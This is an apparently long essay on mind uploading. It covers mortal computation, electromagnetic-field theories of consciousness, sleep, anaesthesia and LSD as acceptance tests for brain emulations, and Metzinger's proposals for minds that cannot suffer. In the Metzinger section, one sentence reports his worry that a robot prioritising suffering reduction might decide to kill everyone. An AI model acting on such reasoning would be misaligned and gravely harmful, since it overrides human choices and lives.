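The more literally you take the life requirement, the more it demands of a design. If regulation is what matters, engineers should simulate the body as well as the brain, including hormones, blood sugar and internal organs, and let them affect the simulated neurons. A robot with energy needs and parts that could fail would come closer to meeting the requirement, since Seth allows that it could have a real though non-biological form of self-regulation, without self-production. If self-production is what matters, the hardware must be alive. Companies already connect cultured neurons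 to computers, but nobody knows how to grow tissue with a particular person's connections, and doing so would be more like making a second brain than uploading.

### Processes that digital computers only approximate

A digital computer works in steps, on numbers with a limited number of digits. Brains don't obviously work that way, since a neuron can fire at any moment and its membrane voltage can take any value within a range. Seth adds that a computation in Alan Turing's sense depends on the order of its steps but not on their timing, whereas fine differences in timing may matter to a brain. If timing matters to experience, running an emulation hundreds of times slower than a brain could change what it feels or stop it feeling anything.

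The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini doubts that engineers will build realistic simulations of human brains or that such simulations would have minds like the originals', and he denies that anyone would survive as one. Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, gives Piccinini's reason: the brain's causal mechanisms span several levels and are hard to reduce, so neither emulation nor gradual replacement would work. Piccinini still thinks brains compute. According to Seth, he holds that neural computation mixes continuous and discrete signals, and so depends more on its material than an artificial neural network's operations do.

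Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold a similar position, which they call biological computationalism. They think conscious processing depends on a kind of computation characteristic of living brains, in which discrete events such as spikes occur within continuous dynamics and no level of detail is cleanly separate from the levels below it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) places them among the critics of the idea that consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of. They leave open the possibility that suitable artificial hardware could compute in this way and support a mind.

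All of these arguments have three premises: consciousness depends on some process, a digital computer can only approximate it, and an approximation isn't enough for consciousness. The third premise is the weakest, but critics of uploading spend most of their effort on the second.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the state of the whole system. A standard 64-bit number keeps 53 significant binary digits, so if a rounding error in the last digit doubled every millisecond, it would be as large as the number itself within about 53 milliseconds. A digital model of a chaotic brain would soon be in a different state from the original. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the same is true of weather models, which can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year but do reproduce how hurricanes form, how fast they move and how large they get. An emulation that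 diverged from the original's exact sequence of states could still behave as that kind of brain does.

A simpler reply is that your experience can't depend on your brain following one exact sequence of states, because even a perfect physical duplicate of you wouldn't follow it. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in your head. If the brain is chaotic and one molecule had moved slightly differently a minute ago, your brain would now be in a different state, but you would still be conscious.

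So the critic has to name a process that tolerates random noise but not rounding, and show that it matters to experience. Klatzmann and Doerig know of no proposal that meets both requirements. Experiments have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron combines signals arriving on its branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce the part that matters for consciousness. Other features of the brain may be extremely hard to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

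Researchers can use measures that Seth describes to test for the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped for, meaning a cut-off below which a simulation can ignore finer detail. Suppose neuroscientists recorded the firing of some neurons and the chemistry inside them. If the two together predicted later firing better than earlier firing alone did, the cut-off would have to lie below the level of firing, or might not exist. Even then, engineers would have reason to simulate more of the chemistry before abandoning digital computers.

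### Computations that die with their hardware

The same program can run on many computers, and it survives as long as one of them does. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation", in which what a device has learned depends so much on its own physical quirks that it can't be moved to another device and is lost when the device breaks.

Seth describes a real example in which Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution to configure reprogrammable chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far their components were from the chip's power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

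The argument against digital consciousness is based on energy use. Digital computers need constant error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, and this uses a lot of power. Brains use very little, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. An upload on an ordinary computer would run a different kind of computation. Seth reports that Kleiner used a formal proof to reach the related conclusion that if consciousness is computation, it must be mortal computation, and standard AI can't be conscious.

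Seth notices a difficulty with tying consciousness to mortal computation. If consciousness is a matter of computation, on some readings a good enough simulation of a mortal computation should be conscious, even on an ordinary computer. He suggests that the simulation may not be conscious because it involves different computations, or that consciousness isn't computation. Thompson's chips raise another problem. They used mortal computation, but an ordinary program could do the same jobs at any reasonable temperature. Brains may likewise use mortal computation because it is efficient, which wouldn't show that consciousness requires it.

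Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, uses mortal computation to argue that uploading fails even if the upload is conscious. He lists three features of mortal computation that he also finds in consciousness. Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, and the brain's energy use drops sharply in deep anaesthesia and coma. Each mortal system has its own unrepeatable structure and history, just as every experience belongs to one particular subject. Mortal computation also decays with its hardware, as consciousness fades in illness and death. An upload without these features would feel nothing, so surviving as one would be pointless. An upload with them would be conscious, but its consciousness would be tied to its own hardware and history, and so would belong to the upload rather than to the person who was uploaded.

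The parallels are suggestive, but two of them also apply to computers, which need a constant supply of energy and wear out. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the idea that each conscious system is unrepeatable. The fact that your toothache is yours doesn't establish this, because two copies of you could each have their own toothache.

The conclusion that the upload's consciousness isn't "mine" also depends on a theory of personal identity. If a person survives wherever their memories and character continue in the right way, they could still survive on new hardware with its own quirks. Wang assumes that identity follows the physical mechanism, which may be right, but people who expect to survive uploading deny this. Someone who only wants to make a conscious digital mind can accept his whole argument, since he allows that an upload with the right hardware could be conscious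 in its own right.

Wang's more interesting argument is that gradually replacing our neurons would be fatal, even though they change all the time without killing us. In ordinary life, he says, the brain maintains and repairs itself, and absorbs each change into its own regulation. In an upload, he argues, outside engineers do the rebuilding, and damage to the person's unique structure accumulates until the result is a different person. This description fits finished silicon parts, each identical to a million others, but a part that began untuned and spent months adjusting to its neighbours in one brain would acquire the kind of individual history he thinks matters. His argument is therefore more a reason to prefer slow replacement with adaptive parts than a reason to think no replacement could work.

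A designer who took mortal computation seriously would build analogue hardware, which could be neuromorphic, and let each device learn its own settings. The upload would then lose much of what attracts people to uploading, because nobody could back it up or transmit it elsewhere as data, and it would die when its hardware failed.

### Fields and the boundary of a mind

When you watch a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its colour, shape and motion, yet you see one ball. Explaining how the brain produces this unity is called the binding problem. The related boundary problem is to explain why an experience stops where it does. Your neurons affect one another, but they also affect your muscles, and when you talk to a friend, they affect her neurons too. A theory therefore has to explain why your experience includes activity from both sides of your brain but none from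 hers. Integrated information theory uses a calculation to determine where the boundary lies, while proponents of field theories look for a physical object that is already in one piece.

The philosopher David Pearce thinks digital computers can't bind features into a single experience, however intelligently they behave. He argues that experience is unified, that separate parts don't become one subject just by sending each other signals, and that a digital computer consists only of separate parts sending signals. In his view, a computer could identify a red ball and describe it perfectly while nothing in it experienced the ball as a whole. Neurons also look like separate parts, so he proposes that the brain is unified by quantum coherence, in which many neurons briefly share a single quantum state.

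Most physicists would expect heat to destroy such a state almost at once, and a well-known estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark gives it less than a trillionth of a second. Pearce accepts that the states would be very short-lived and proposes looking for the interference patterns that overlapping quantum states can leave. Seth points out that quantum effects may turn out to be involved in how anaesthetics work, but that this could still be a fact about brains with no consequences for other minds. If a theory holds that quantum effects are essential to consciousness, it implies that conventional computers can't be conscious, though quantum computers might be.

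Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy instead suggested in 2023 that each conscious mind could be a closed region of an electromagnetic field. The electrical activity of neurons creates a field that spreads continuously through the brain, so nobody has to explain how it is assembled from separate parts. That helps with binding but makes the boundary problem worse, because the field extends beyond the skull. To address this, they use the field's topology, the features of its shape that stretching and bending don't change. A field can contain closed regions, much as a soap film can pinch off into a separate bubble. Whether a region is closed is not a matter of degree and doesn't depend on the observer.

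The idea usefully specifies what kind of boundary would suffice, but it has almost no experimental support. Seth mentions field theories only briefly, along with a suggestion by the biochemist Nick Lane that strong fields produced by metabolism may influence how neurons fire. Even if they do, that would show only that fields affect the brain, not that a closed region of the field is a mind.

The field's influence on neurons matters, though, because without it the field plays no part in your report that your experience is unified, just as a high Φ plays no part in Tononi's claim to be conscious. The field theorist would then lose the main evidence that there is any unity to explain. A functionalist can explain these reports more easily. Information about the ball's colour, shape and motion reaches the same systems for memory, speech and action, so you can think about them together and say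 so. Pearce would answer that this explains the reports but not the unity, though he too learned about other people's unified experiences from their reports.

To test the theory, researchers would have to predict experience from the field and not just from neural firing. They would have to specify in advance which feature of the field forms the boundary, map it in living brains, and check that it disappears in dreamless sleep and returns in dreams. Success would still be ambiguous, because neural firing changes at the same time. The decisive experiment would break up the closed region while leaving neural activity almost unchanged, then ask the subject whether anything had changed. This is very hard because the field comes largely from that same neural activity.

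MRI scanners already provide a rough test of theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field. They surround the head with a magnetic field tens of thousands of times as strong as the Earth's, yet people inside them still have ordinary, unified experiences. A defender can reply that a steady magnetic field doesn't disturb the relevant electrical patterns. That may be true, but then the theory must specify those patterns before anyone can test it.

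Pearce's view rules out uploading to digital computers. A field theory is slightly less restrictive, because chips have electromagnetic fields too, but those fields have little to do with the mind a chip emulates. Engineers lay out circuits so that the field around one wire won't disturb its neighbours, since interference can turn a 0 into a 1. An upload built to satisfy a field theory would need hardware whose parts influence one another through a shared field, much as a brain's do, with a boundary that encloses the whole of one mind and no other.

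## Sleep, anaesthesia and psychedelic states as tests of an emulation

Scientists learn much of what they know about consciousness by watching it come and go. Supporters of nearly every theory appeal to what happens in sleep, during seizures or under anaesthesia. An accurate brain emulation should go through similar changes, so its builders could check whether it falls asleep, stops responding when they simulate an anaesthetic, and hallucinates when they simulate LSD. An upload that failed these tests might have a fault that nobody would notice in its normal waking behaviour.

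### Global states and the dispute over levels

A global state of consciousness is the overall condition of a conscious mind, such as ordinary waking, dreaming or being on LSD. Within a global state, you have particular experiences, such as hearing a dog bark. You could hear the same bark awake or in a dream, but when awake you can also wonder whose dog it is, look out of the window and remember the bark tomorrow.

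Doctors and scientists often rank global states of consciousness by level, with deep anaesthesia near the bottom and alert waking at the top. In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued that a single ranking doesn't work. To use one, we would have to decide, for example, whether someone in a vivid dream is more conscious than someone who is awake but drowsy, when the dreamer has richer imagery but only the drowsy person can answer a question. They proposed describing global states along several dimensions instead, including what can enter a person's experience and how far the person can use it to think and act.

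Bayne and Olivia Carter applied this idea to psychedelics in 2018. Users often describe the psychedelic state as a higher state of consciousness. Bayne and Carter concluded that psychedelics enhance some aspects of experience but seriously impair many of the abilities we associate with consciousness. If so, the state is neither higher nor lower than waking.

The dispute over whether consciousness comes in levels affects how much a test of an emulation has to measure. One number might be enough if it does, but otherwise an emulation could produce the right number while in the wrong state.

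### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful single number so far is the perturbational complexity index, the test for unresponsive patients that integrated information theory inspired. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, calculate it in four steps:

1. A magnetic coil sends a brief pulse through the skull into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response for about 300 milliseconds.
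2. Software works out which patches of cortex responded and when. It fills in a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each moment, writing 1 where a patch was significantly active and 0 elsewhere.
3. A compression algorithm measures how much information the grid contains.
4. The researchers divide the result by the value they would expect from a random grid with the same proportion of 1s.

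If the pulse stays local, the grid is nearly empty and compresses well. If the whole cortex does the same thing at once, the grid is full but repetitive, so it also compresses well. The index is high only when the pulse spreads widely and different areas respond in different ways. A higher score doesn't always mean more consciousness. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that a completely random system would score 1, while awake people score about half that.

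Casali's team analysed 208 sessions with 52 people. Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, then gave 18 volunteers one of three anaesthetics, six people to each drug, until they stopped responding to anything. The three rows for full anaesthesia come from Sarasso's team and the others from Casali's:

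| State | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.20–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.08–0.24 |
| Ketamine anaesthesia | 0.35–0.55 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (awake but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |

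Researchers now commonly treat 0.31 as the threshold for consciousness. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025), for example, uses this threshold in reanalysing data on the same three drugs.

When the volunteers came round, nobody who had been given propofol or xenon described any experience, although one person in the xenon group thought they had felt something just before waking. All six people given ketamine had been just as unresponsive, but they reported long, vivid dreams that had nothing to do with the room they were in. Anyone who judged consciousness by responses would have thought all six were unconscious, while the index correctly classified them as conscious.

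The index doesn't identify which conscious state someone is in. One sleeper in Casali's study scored 0.46 during REM sleep and described a dream on waking, and several people who were wide awake scored about the same. An upload in a permanent ketamine dream could therefore pass a test based on the index alone. Casali and colleagues describe it as an index of the "level of consciousness", but their results fit Bayne's view at least as well, because the index seems to detect whether there is any experience without ranking kinds of experience.

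### What a model tuned to waking can miss

When you fall asleep, your wiring stays the same, but according to Sarasso and colleagues, the brainstem cells that release neuromodulators fire less, which lets potassium flow more easily out of neurons in the cortex. These neurons then begin to switch together between activity and silence, and a magnetic pulse sets off one large, uniform wave instead of the complex response it produces during wakefulness. A modeller with only waking recordings could match them all with a fixed neuromodulator setting and never discover that it changes during sleep in a real brain.

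*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) describes a model that can make these changes. To simulate non-REM sleep, the researchers made neurons' firing taper off much more quickly by raising the current responsible from 5 to 120 picoamperes. To simulate anaesthetics like propofol, they made firing taper off slightly more quickly and lengthened inhibitory signals from 5 to 7 milliseconds. They then gave the model a simulated pulse 60 times in each condition and found that its responses were less complex in simulated sleep and anaesthesia than in waking.

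The model also shows why it is worth testing several drugs. It treats the blocking of NMDA receptors, which carry some of the brain's excitatory signals, as another cause of unconsciousness, and its index falls as a result. That fits xenon but not ketamine, which also blocks NMDA receptors but left the volunteers' index high. Sarasso's team suggest that ketamine lacks xenon's effect on potassium currents, and note that it raises levels of acetylcholine, a neuromodulator associated with REM sleep. An emulation that represented both drugs only as NMDA blockers would produce the wrong index for at least one of them, which would show the engineers that it was missing something.

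Researchers can also use whole-brain models to find ways to move a brain from one state to another. *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics* (2024) describes models that identify which regions to stimulate to force a change from sleep to waking. An engineer could stimulate the same regions in an emulation and compare the results with those from a brain.

### A model of the brain on LSD

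The best evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough for an emulation comes from *Whole-Brain Multimodal Neuroimaging Model Using Serotonin Receptor Maps Explains Non-linear Functional Effects* (Deco, Cruzat and colleagues, 2018). Its model divides the brain into 90 regions and treats each as a population of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with connections between regions averaged from scans of 16 people. The team wanted the model to match the brain activity of 15 other people, who listened to music in a scanner on two days, once after an injection of 75 micrograms of LSD and once after a placebo.

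To compare the model with the volunteers, the team measured which regions were active together during one minute, repeated this for overlapping minutes throughout the scan, and calculated how similar each minute's pattern was to every other's. This gives a distribution of similarity scores for the brain and another for the model. The mismatch between them is

D = maxₓ |F_model(x) − F_brain(x)|

where F(x) is the proportion of scores that are no higher than x. A perfect match gives D = 0.

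The team first fitted the model to the placebo scans by adjusting one number, the overall strength of the connections. They then kept that number fixed and added a map of the serotonin 2A receptor, the main target of LSD, based on scans of 210 people. The receptor affects a region's gain, meaning how sharply its firing rises as its input increases. In outline, the gain of region i becomes

gᵢ = g(1 + s·rᵢ)

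where g is the ordinary gain, rᵢ is the density of receptors in the region, and s is a single number for the whole brain. Setting s to about 0.2 gave the best match to the LSD scans, with D at about 0.045.

The match depended on where the receptors were. When the team shuffled the 90 densities among the regions 200 times, the match got significantly worse. Giving every region the same density made it worse still. Maps of three other serotonin receptors, and of the protein that clears serotonin, also did worse than the 2A map. The 1A map came closest. *From neurotransmitters to networks*, a review of such models, describes it as performing nearly as well as the 2A map, though Deco's team found the difference significant. This isn't surprising, because LSD also acts on the 1A receptor.

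Adding the receptor map to the placebo model made its match to the scans steadily worse as s increased. Someone building an emulation from the placebo scans alone would have had no reason to include the receptors, because their contribution showed up only in an unusual state.

The model is still far from an emulation. It combines the wiring of one group of people, the receptors of a second and the brain activity of a third, so it doesn't model any one person. The team chose s to fit the LSD scans, so they didn't predict the drug's effect in advance. They partly addressed this problem by fitting the model to half the participants and testing it on the other half, where it did equally well.

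### Letting serotonin respond

In Deco's model, the drug changes the neurons but the neurons have no effect on the supply of serotonin. Kringelbach, Cruzat and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic coupling of whole-brain neuronal and neurotransmitter systems*, made the influence run both ways. They modelled nine people who had received 2 milligrams of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, by injection. Most of the brain's serotonin comes from the raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. In simplified form, the concentration of serotonin, c, changes at the rate

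dc/dt = aR − Vc/(K + c)

where R is how fast the raphe neurons are firing and a is how much serotonin they release. The last term describes how the brain clears it away. V is the fastest possible rate of clearance, and K is the concentration at which clearance runs at half that rate. The other regions affect R through their connections to the raphe nucleus, and serotonin affects those regions through their receptors.

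The model matched the psilocybin scans well, but not when the team disconnected the serotonin system. More surprisingly, it also stopped matching them well when the team let the model settle and then fixed serotonin at its average level, so that it no longer responded to the model's activity. If this is right, an emulation has to let the serotonin level change with the brain's activity, because setting it correctly once isn't enough.

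However, nine people is a very small sample. The reported differences have p-values below one in a million, but these seem to come from comparing repeated runs of the model, which can't show whether other people would respond in the same way. Many combinations of the two settings that control serotonin's effects also fitted almost equally well, so the scans didn't determine the true values.

Later work has moved towards more detail and more drugs. Burt and colleagues, in *Transcriptomics-informed large-scale cortical model captures topography of pharmacological neuroimaging effects of LSD*, used maps of gene activity to model the receptors, and could partly match how individuals differed in their response. Piccinini, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2025), in *Transient destabilization of whole brain dynamics induced by N,N-Dimethyltryptamine (DMT)*, studied a psychedelic that wears off much faster.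 (This is Juan Ignacio Piccinini, not the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini.)

### What simulated LSD would need

Suppose Anna took LSD in a brain scanner, and engineers later emulated her brain. They want to know whether the emulation responds to the drug as she did. If Anna was like Deco's volunteers, she noticed the first effects within 15 minutes of the injection, felt them most strongly after 60 to 90 minutes, and stayed near that intensity for about four hours. Perhaps colours looked brighter, music moved her more than usual, and her body didn't quite seem to be hers.

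In *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, Preller and colleagues (2018) gave 24 people LSD alone, LSD with ketanserin (a drug that blocks the serotonin 2A receptor), or a placebo, on different occasions. LSD made sensory and movement areas more connected with the rest of the brain and made the areas that combine information less connected. Ketanserin blocked these changes and everything the participants felt from the LSD. Anna's emulation should therefore also show the same changes in connectivity on simulated LSD, and none of them if the engineers add simulated ketanserin.

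To get these results, the emulation would need at least the following:

| Ingredient | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Serotonin 2A receptors, in the right numbers and places | Ketanserin removes the drug's effects, and models with shuffled receptors fit badly |
| A rule for how the receptor changes a neuron's response | Burt and colleagues trace LSD's effects to the gain of the cortex's main excitatory neurons |
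| Serotonin cells that respond to the rest of the brain | Freezing serotonin ruined the psilocybin model |
| LSD's other targets | The drug also acts on other serotonin receptors and on dopamine receptors |
| A drug concentration that rises and falls | The effects have a characteristic timing |
| Senses, and some means of reporting | Many of the known effects are changes in what people see and hear |

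The last two are easy, since an engineer can type in a concentration curve and connect a simulated ear. The receptors are much harder. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has no serotonin receptors for LSD to act on, and electron microscopes show very little about which receptors a synapse has. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an alternative called expansion microscopy. Researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can see its synapses, and mark particular molecules with chemical labels. Anna's engineers would need something like this, because an average receptor map from 210 other people wouldn't show how she differed from them.

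LSD's other targets belong on the list because ketanserin shows only that the 2A receptor is necessary for the drug's effects, not that it is sufficient. *Differential contributions of serotonergic and dopaminergic functional connectivity to the phenomenology* links both the serotonin and the dopamine systems to what people experience on LSD.

None of this yet requires simulating single molecules. The LSD model simulated average activity across whole brain regions, the third of Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels, and added a receptor map. This is encouraging for uploaders because it suggests they can represent neuromodulation with a few extra quantities. But a coarse model can match a brain scan partly because the scan is coarse too, measuring blood oxygen every two seconds. If Anna saw a lattice of green hexagons crawling across the ceiling, one number for her whole visual cortex couldn't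 reproduce it.

The engineers could also rig the test unintentionally, because they have to program the effects of simulated LSD themselves. If they adjust those effects until the emulation matches Anna's LSD scans, a match will prove very little. They should set the effects using what chemists know about the receptors, tune the rest of the emulation on recordings of Anna sober, and look at her LSD scans only at the end. This test is much harder to pass by accident than another test of ordinary waking behaviour.

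### Roberts, Smart and Pearce

Some writers think non-ordinary states matter for more than finding engineering faults. Thomas Roberts, in Reality Sandwich's *Mindapps and the Neurosingularity Project*, accuses transhumanists of the "Single-state Fallacy", the assumption that all worthwhile thinking happens in our ordinary waking state. He calls methods of producing other states, such as meditation, hypnosis and psychedelics, "mindapps". In his view, each state has its own abilities, just as each phone app has its own function. If so, an upload limited to the ordinary waking state would lack the abilities that other states provide.

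His evidence that other states are useful is weak. He cites a 1966 study in which a mescaline session reportedly led scientists, engineers and designers to solutions for 44 problems they had been unable to solve. But the study had no control group, and some participants might have found their solutions by spending a quiet day on the problem without the drug.

Roberts has a stronger case if the fallacy is about theories of consciousness. When we are awake, consciousness goes along with responding to our surroundings, controlling our attention and having a clear sense of who we are. A theorist who studied only waking people could easily mistake any of these for part of consciousness. People who dream under ketamine show that responding isn't necessary, and people on psychedelics can have intense experiences when their attention is poor. Some also report losing their sense of self, which raises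 the separate question of whether designers should aim for that.

Andrew Smart goes further in *Beyond Zero and One* (2015), arguing that we haven't created real artificial intelligence unless we can build a robot that trips on acid. Predictive theories such as Seth's give this proposal some support, because they treat a hallucination as a guess that is no longer constrained by the evidence. A machine that could hallucinate would at least be making guesses of its own, which a thermostat doesn't do even when it misreads the temperature.

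As a test of consciousness, though, it can give both false negatives and false positives. The people who took ketanserin with their LSD couldn't trip, but they were certainly conscious. Smart could reply that they still had the capacity and the drug was blocking it, but that wouldn't apply to someone born without working 2A receptors, and it would be odd to conclude that such a person felt nothing. As for false positives, Google's DeepDream program was already producing psychedelic-looking pictures in 2015 by exaggerating the patterns that an image-recognition network had found in a photograph, and few people thought the network was having a psychedelic experience.

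Pearce makes a different argument in a 2008 diary entry. He claims that psychedelics give us an "immensely richer evidential base" for theories of mind, and compares people who refuse to consider this evidence to the cardinals who supposedly wouldn't look through Galileo's telescope. Someone born deaf can't work out what music sounds like, however clever they are. Pearce thinks most of us are in the same position with many kinds of experience, and can learn about them only by changing our brains.

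Theorists have good reason to collect evidence from unusual states, because a theory that explains waking vision perfectly but can't explain a DMT trip is incomplete. Designers also have some reason to keep brain receptors with no known use in waking life, since removing them could rule out kinds of experience that nobody has yet catalogued. This doesn't show that psychedelic experience is required for consciousness. Pearce wouldn't accept a simulated trip as evidence of experience, because he doesn't believe that a digital computer could bind the hallucinations into one mind.

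### Could an upload simply leave them out?

Advocates of uploading may consider these tests irrelevant. Human brains respond to LSD because a molecule derived from a fungus happens to fit one of their receptors. Nobody would reject an upload because it couldn't catch a cold or get a hangover, and most people would be glad to be immune to xenon anaesthesia.

Simulated LSD is a useful test of an emulation even if the finished upload never needs to respond to the drug. LSD acts on serotonin 2A receptors, which serotonin itself uses all the time, and the serotonin system helps to regulate sleep, mood and learning. If simulated LSD does nothing to Anna's emulation, the engineers may have got serotonin wrong as well, and her upload might then grieve or recover from stress quite differently from the way she did. They should find out why the test failed. If the only problem is that they left out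 how LSD binds to the receptor, they can ignore the failure.

Sleep is a harder case than the effects of LSD, which are accidental, because sleep helps to consolidate memories. An upload that never needed to sleep could use the third of its life that people spend asleep, but an emulation accurate enough to learn as Anna did might also need to sleep as she did. It is safer to build an emulation that sleeps normally and then test what happens without sleep, because an engineer who leaves sleep out from the beginning will have no sleeping version for comparison.

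There is a good case for using sleep, anaesthesia and psychedelic states as acceptance tests for a copy of a human brain. There is hardly any case for applying them to a digital mind designed from scratch, because it has no original to match, and failing to fall asleep would show only that it wasn't built like a human brain.

### Passing without feeling

Suppose Anna's emulation passes all these tests. It sleeps, dreams, becomes unresponsive under simulated propofol, and says the ceiling is breathing when given simulated LSD. The engineers have learned a lot about its accuracy, but they still can't tell whether it feels anything.

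The engineers can't use the complexity index to settle whether their emulation is conscious. The 2025 model of anaesthesia already gives a more complex response when it simulates waking than when it simulates sleep, and nobody claims that it is conscious when it simulates waking. Tononi, who helped to develop the index, would presumably agree. On his theory, an emulation running on an ordinary computer could score 0.55 on the index while the computer had almost no integrated information. The engineers can send a simulated pulse into the simulated cortex, which tests the model, or a real pulse into the processor, which would probably crash it. The threshold of 0.31 comes from human brains, and applying it to either the model or the processor would assume that what holds for brains also holds for computers.

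*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) warns that even in brains, similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness. It recommends disturbing the brain and observing the response, which can reveal differences that resting activity hides. This is very useful for testing patients, but an emulation can also reproduce the response to a disturbance, whether or not it feels anything.

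A functionalist should still take these tests more seriously than a conversation, because they check far more of the brain's organisation. An emulation that gets this organisation wrong in sleep may well have got it wrong in waking too.

### How far to trust the reports

All of this evidence depends on what people report afterwards, and we should expect reports of unusual states to be unreliable. Sarasso and colleagues admit that their volunteers may have forgotten dreams or made them up on waking, although they think it unlikely that all twelve people who had propofol or xenon forgot. If a few did forget, the index might be missing some kinds of experience. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (2025) looks for dreams during propofol sedation by waking people repeatedly, which leaves them less time to forget.

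The psychedelic studies have other problems. Participants can easily tell LSD from salt water, so the placebo probably fooled few of them. Deco's and Kringelbach's teams used only volunteers who had taken psychedelics before, and such people have firm expectations about the effects. Pearce acknowledges the limits of his own evidence, writing that many altered states are "dross", that they can overwhelm people who try to understand them, and that even his own knowledge of them is fading.

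Reports from people who have taken a psychedelic help an engineer judge an emulation's accuracy mainly when they describe experience. If someone says that the walls were moving, we can usually believe that this is how it seemed to them. But a person who says that they saw the true nature of reality is making a claim about the world, and taking a drug doesn't make them an authority on it.

Engineers could do an experiment with an emulation that nobody can do with a person. They could save its complete state every minute while it was under simulated propofol, then wake a separate copy from each saved state and ask what it had just been experiencing. One awakening would not disturb the next, and each copy would have only a moment to forget. If emulations are conscious, this would produce a better record of anaesthesia than any made before, but the engineers would also create hundreds of confused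 people and have to decide what to do with them.

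## Whether to design minds without an ordinary sense of self

Some people report that their sense of self disappears in deep meditation or on psychedelics, and many describe the loss as a relief. A faithful copy of a brain would normally inherit the original person's sense of self, along with their worries and fear of death. A designer could try to remove these from the copy, or build a new mind that never had them. The main argument for doing so is that a mind without an ordinary self might be unable to suffer.

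### Metzinger's self-model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that people have a self-model but no self, in the sense of an inner thing that owns their experiences. The self-model is the brain's representation of itself as one subject with a body, a past and interests. The brain uses it to control the whole organism. If you lean too far over a balcony, you are frightened because the model represents the body about to fall as yours.

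People rarely notice that their self-model is a model. Metzinger calls a representation transparent if the system using it can't experience it as a representation, much as you look through a clean window without seeing the glass. Dreamers usually take the dream world and the person in it to be real, but in a lucid dream they know they are dreaming, and the model has become opaque.

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, proposes that a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

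1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious self-model, so it can experience a state as its own.
3. A state with negative valence becomes part of that self-model.
4. The self-model is transparent, so the system can't distance itself from the state.

Someone with a bad toothache meets all four conditions. She is awake, the pain is hers, she wants it to stop, and she can't experience it as merely a signal her brain has produced. Metzinger doesn't claim the conditions are sufficient. To be safe, though, he would give moral consideration to any system with a conscious self-model, however simple.

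The second condition is the most doubtful. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that pain "can be detached in thought from the fact that it is mine" and still be just as dreadful. If he is right, a mind without a self could contain an agonising experience that belonged to nobody. Metzinger's definition implies that such an experience isn't suffering, but the definition doesn't make it any better. A designer needs some reason to think that pain stops being awful when it belongs to nobody.

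Evidence from people is hard to interpret because, as Metzinger notes, the sensation of pain is distinct from its unpleasantness. A meditator might say that her knee hurts but the pain isn't hers and doesn't bother her. She may have lost the sense of ownership, the unpleasantness or both. If the unpleasantness disappeared first, removing the self may have had little to do with her relief.

### Six ways to prevent suffering

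Removing any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering as Metzinger defines it. He adds two more options, ending sentient life and changing what a mind identifies with:

| Change | What would be left | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Painlessly end all sentient life | Nothing that can feel | Nearly everyone wants to go on living |
| Remove consciousness | Systems that work but feel nothing | An upload would no longer be worth having |
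| Remove the self-model | Experiences that belong to nobody | The system might lose control of itself |
| Remove preferences | A calm mind that doesn't mind what happens | It might have no reason to act |
| Make the self-model opaque | A model of the organism that the system doesn't take to be itself | Frustrated desires would still occur |
| Make the mind identify with awareness as a whole | Experience without a personal point of view | Nobody knows how to build this |

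Metzinger assumes, without arguing for it, that reducing suffering is much more important than increasing happiness. A designer who disagrees would also have to count what the changes destroy, since a mind with no preferences can't be delighted to get what it wanted. Metzinger recognises that his assumption could have terrible consequences, because a robot whose highest priority was to minimise suffering might decide to kill everyone.

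He also suspects that ordinary life is worse than people admit. In a pilot study at his university in Mainz, philosophy students received ten text messages a day at random times for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would want to relive the preceding moment for ever after death. They chose about 31 per cent of the moments. When he asked instead whether they would want to relive the moment in this life, they chose just over 28 per cent.

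Metzinger says these results can't count as significant, and they provide little evidence about suffering in any case. You might not want to relive brushing your teeth even if you didn't suffer while doing it. He suggests that moments we call neutral often contain slight frustrations that we have given up trying to change. That may be true of some of them, but if we explain away every report of a neutral moment, no report could count against his view.

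### Reports of awareness without a self

A mind can identify with awareness as a whole only if there is such a thing to notice. Metzinger proposes minimal phenomenal experience, which some meditators call pure awareness. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (Agarwal and Edelman, 2020) describes it as being awake and aware without being aware of anything in particular. On this view, it underlies all other experiences, though people usually don't notice it. Metzinger links it to the brainstem system that keeps the brain awake.

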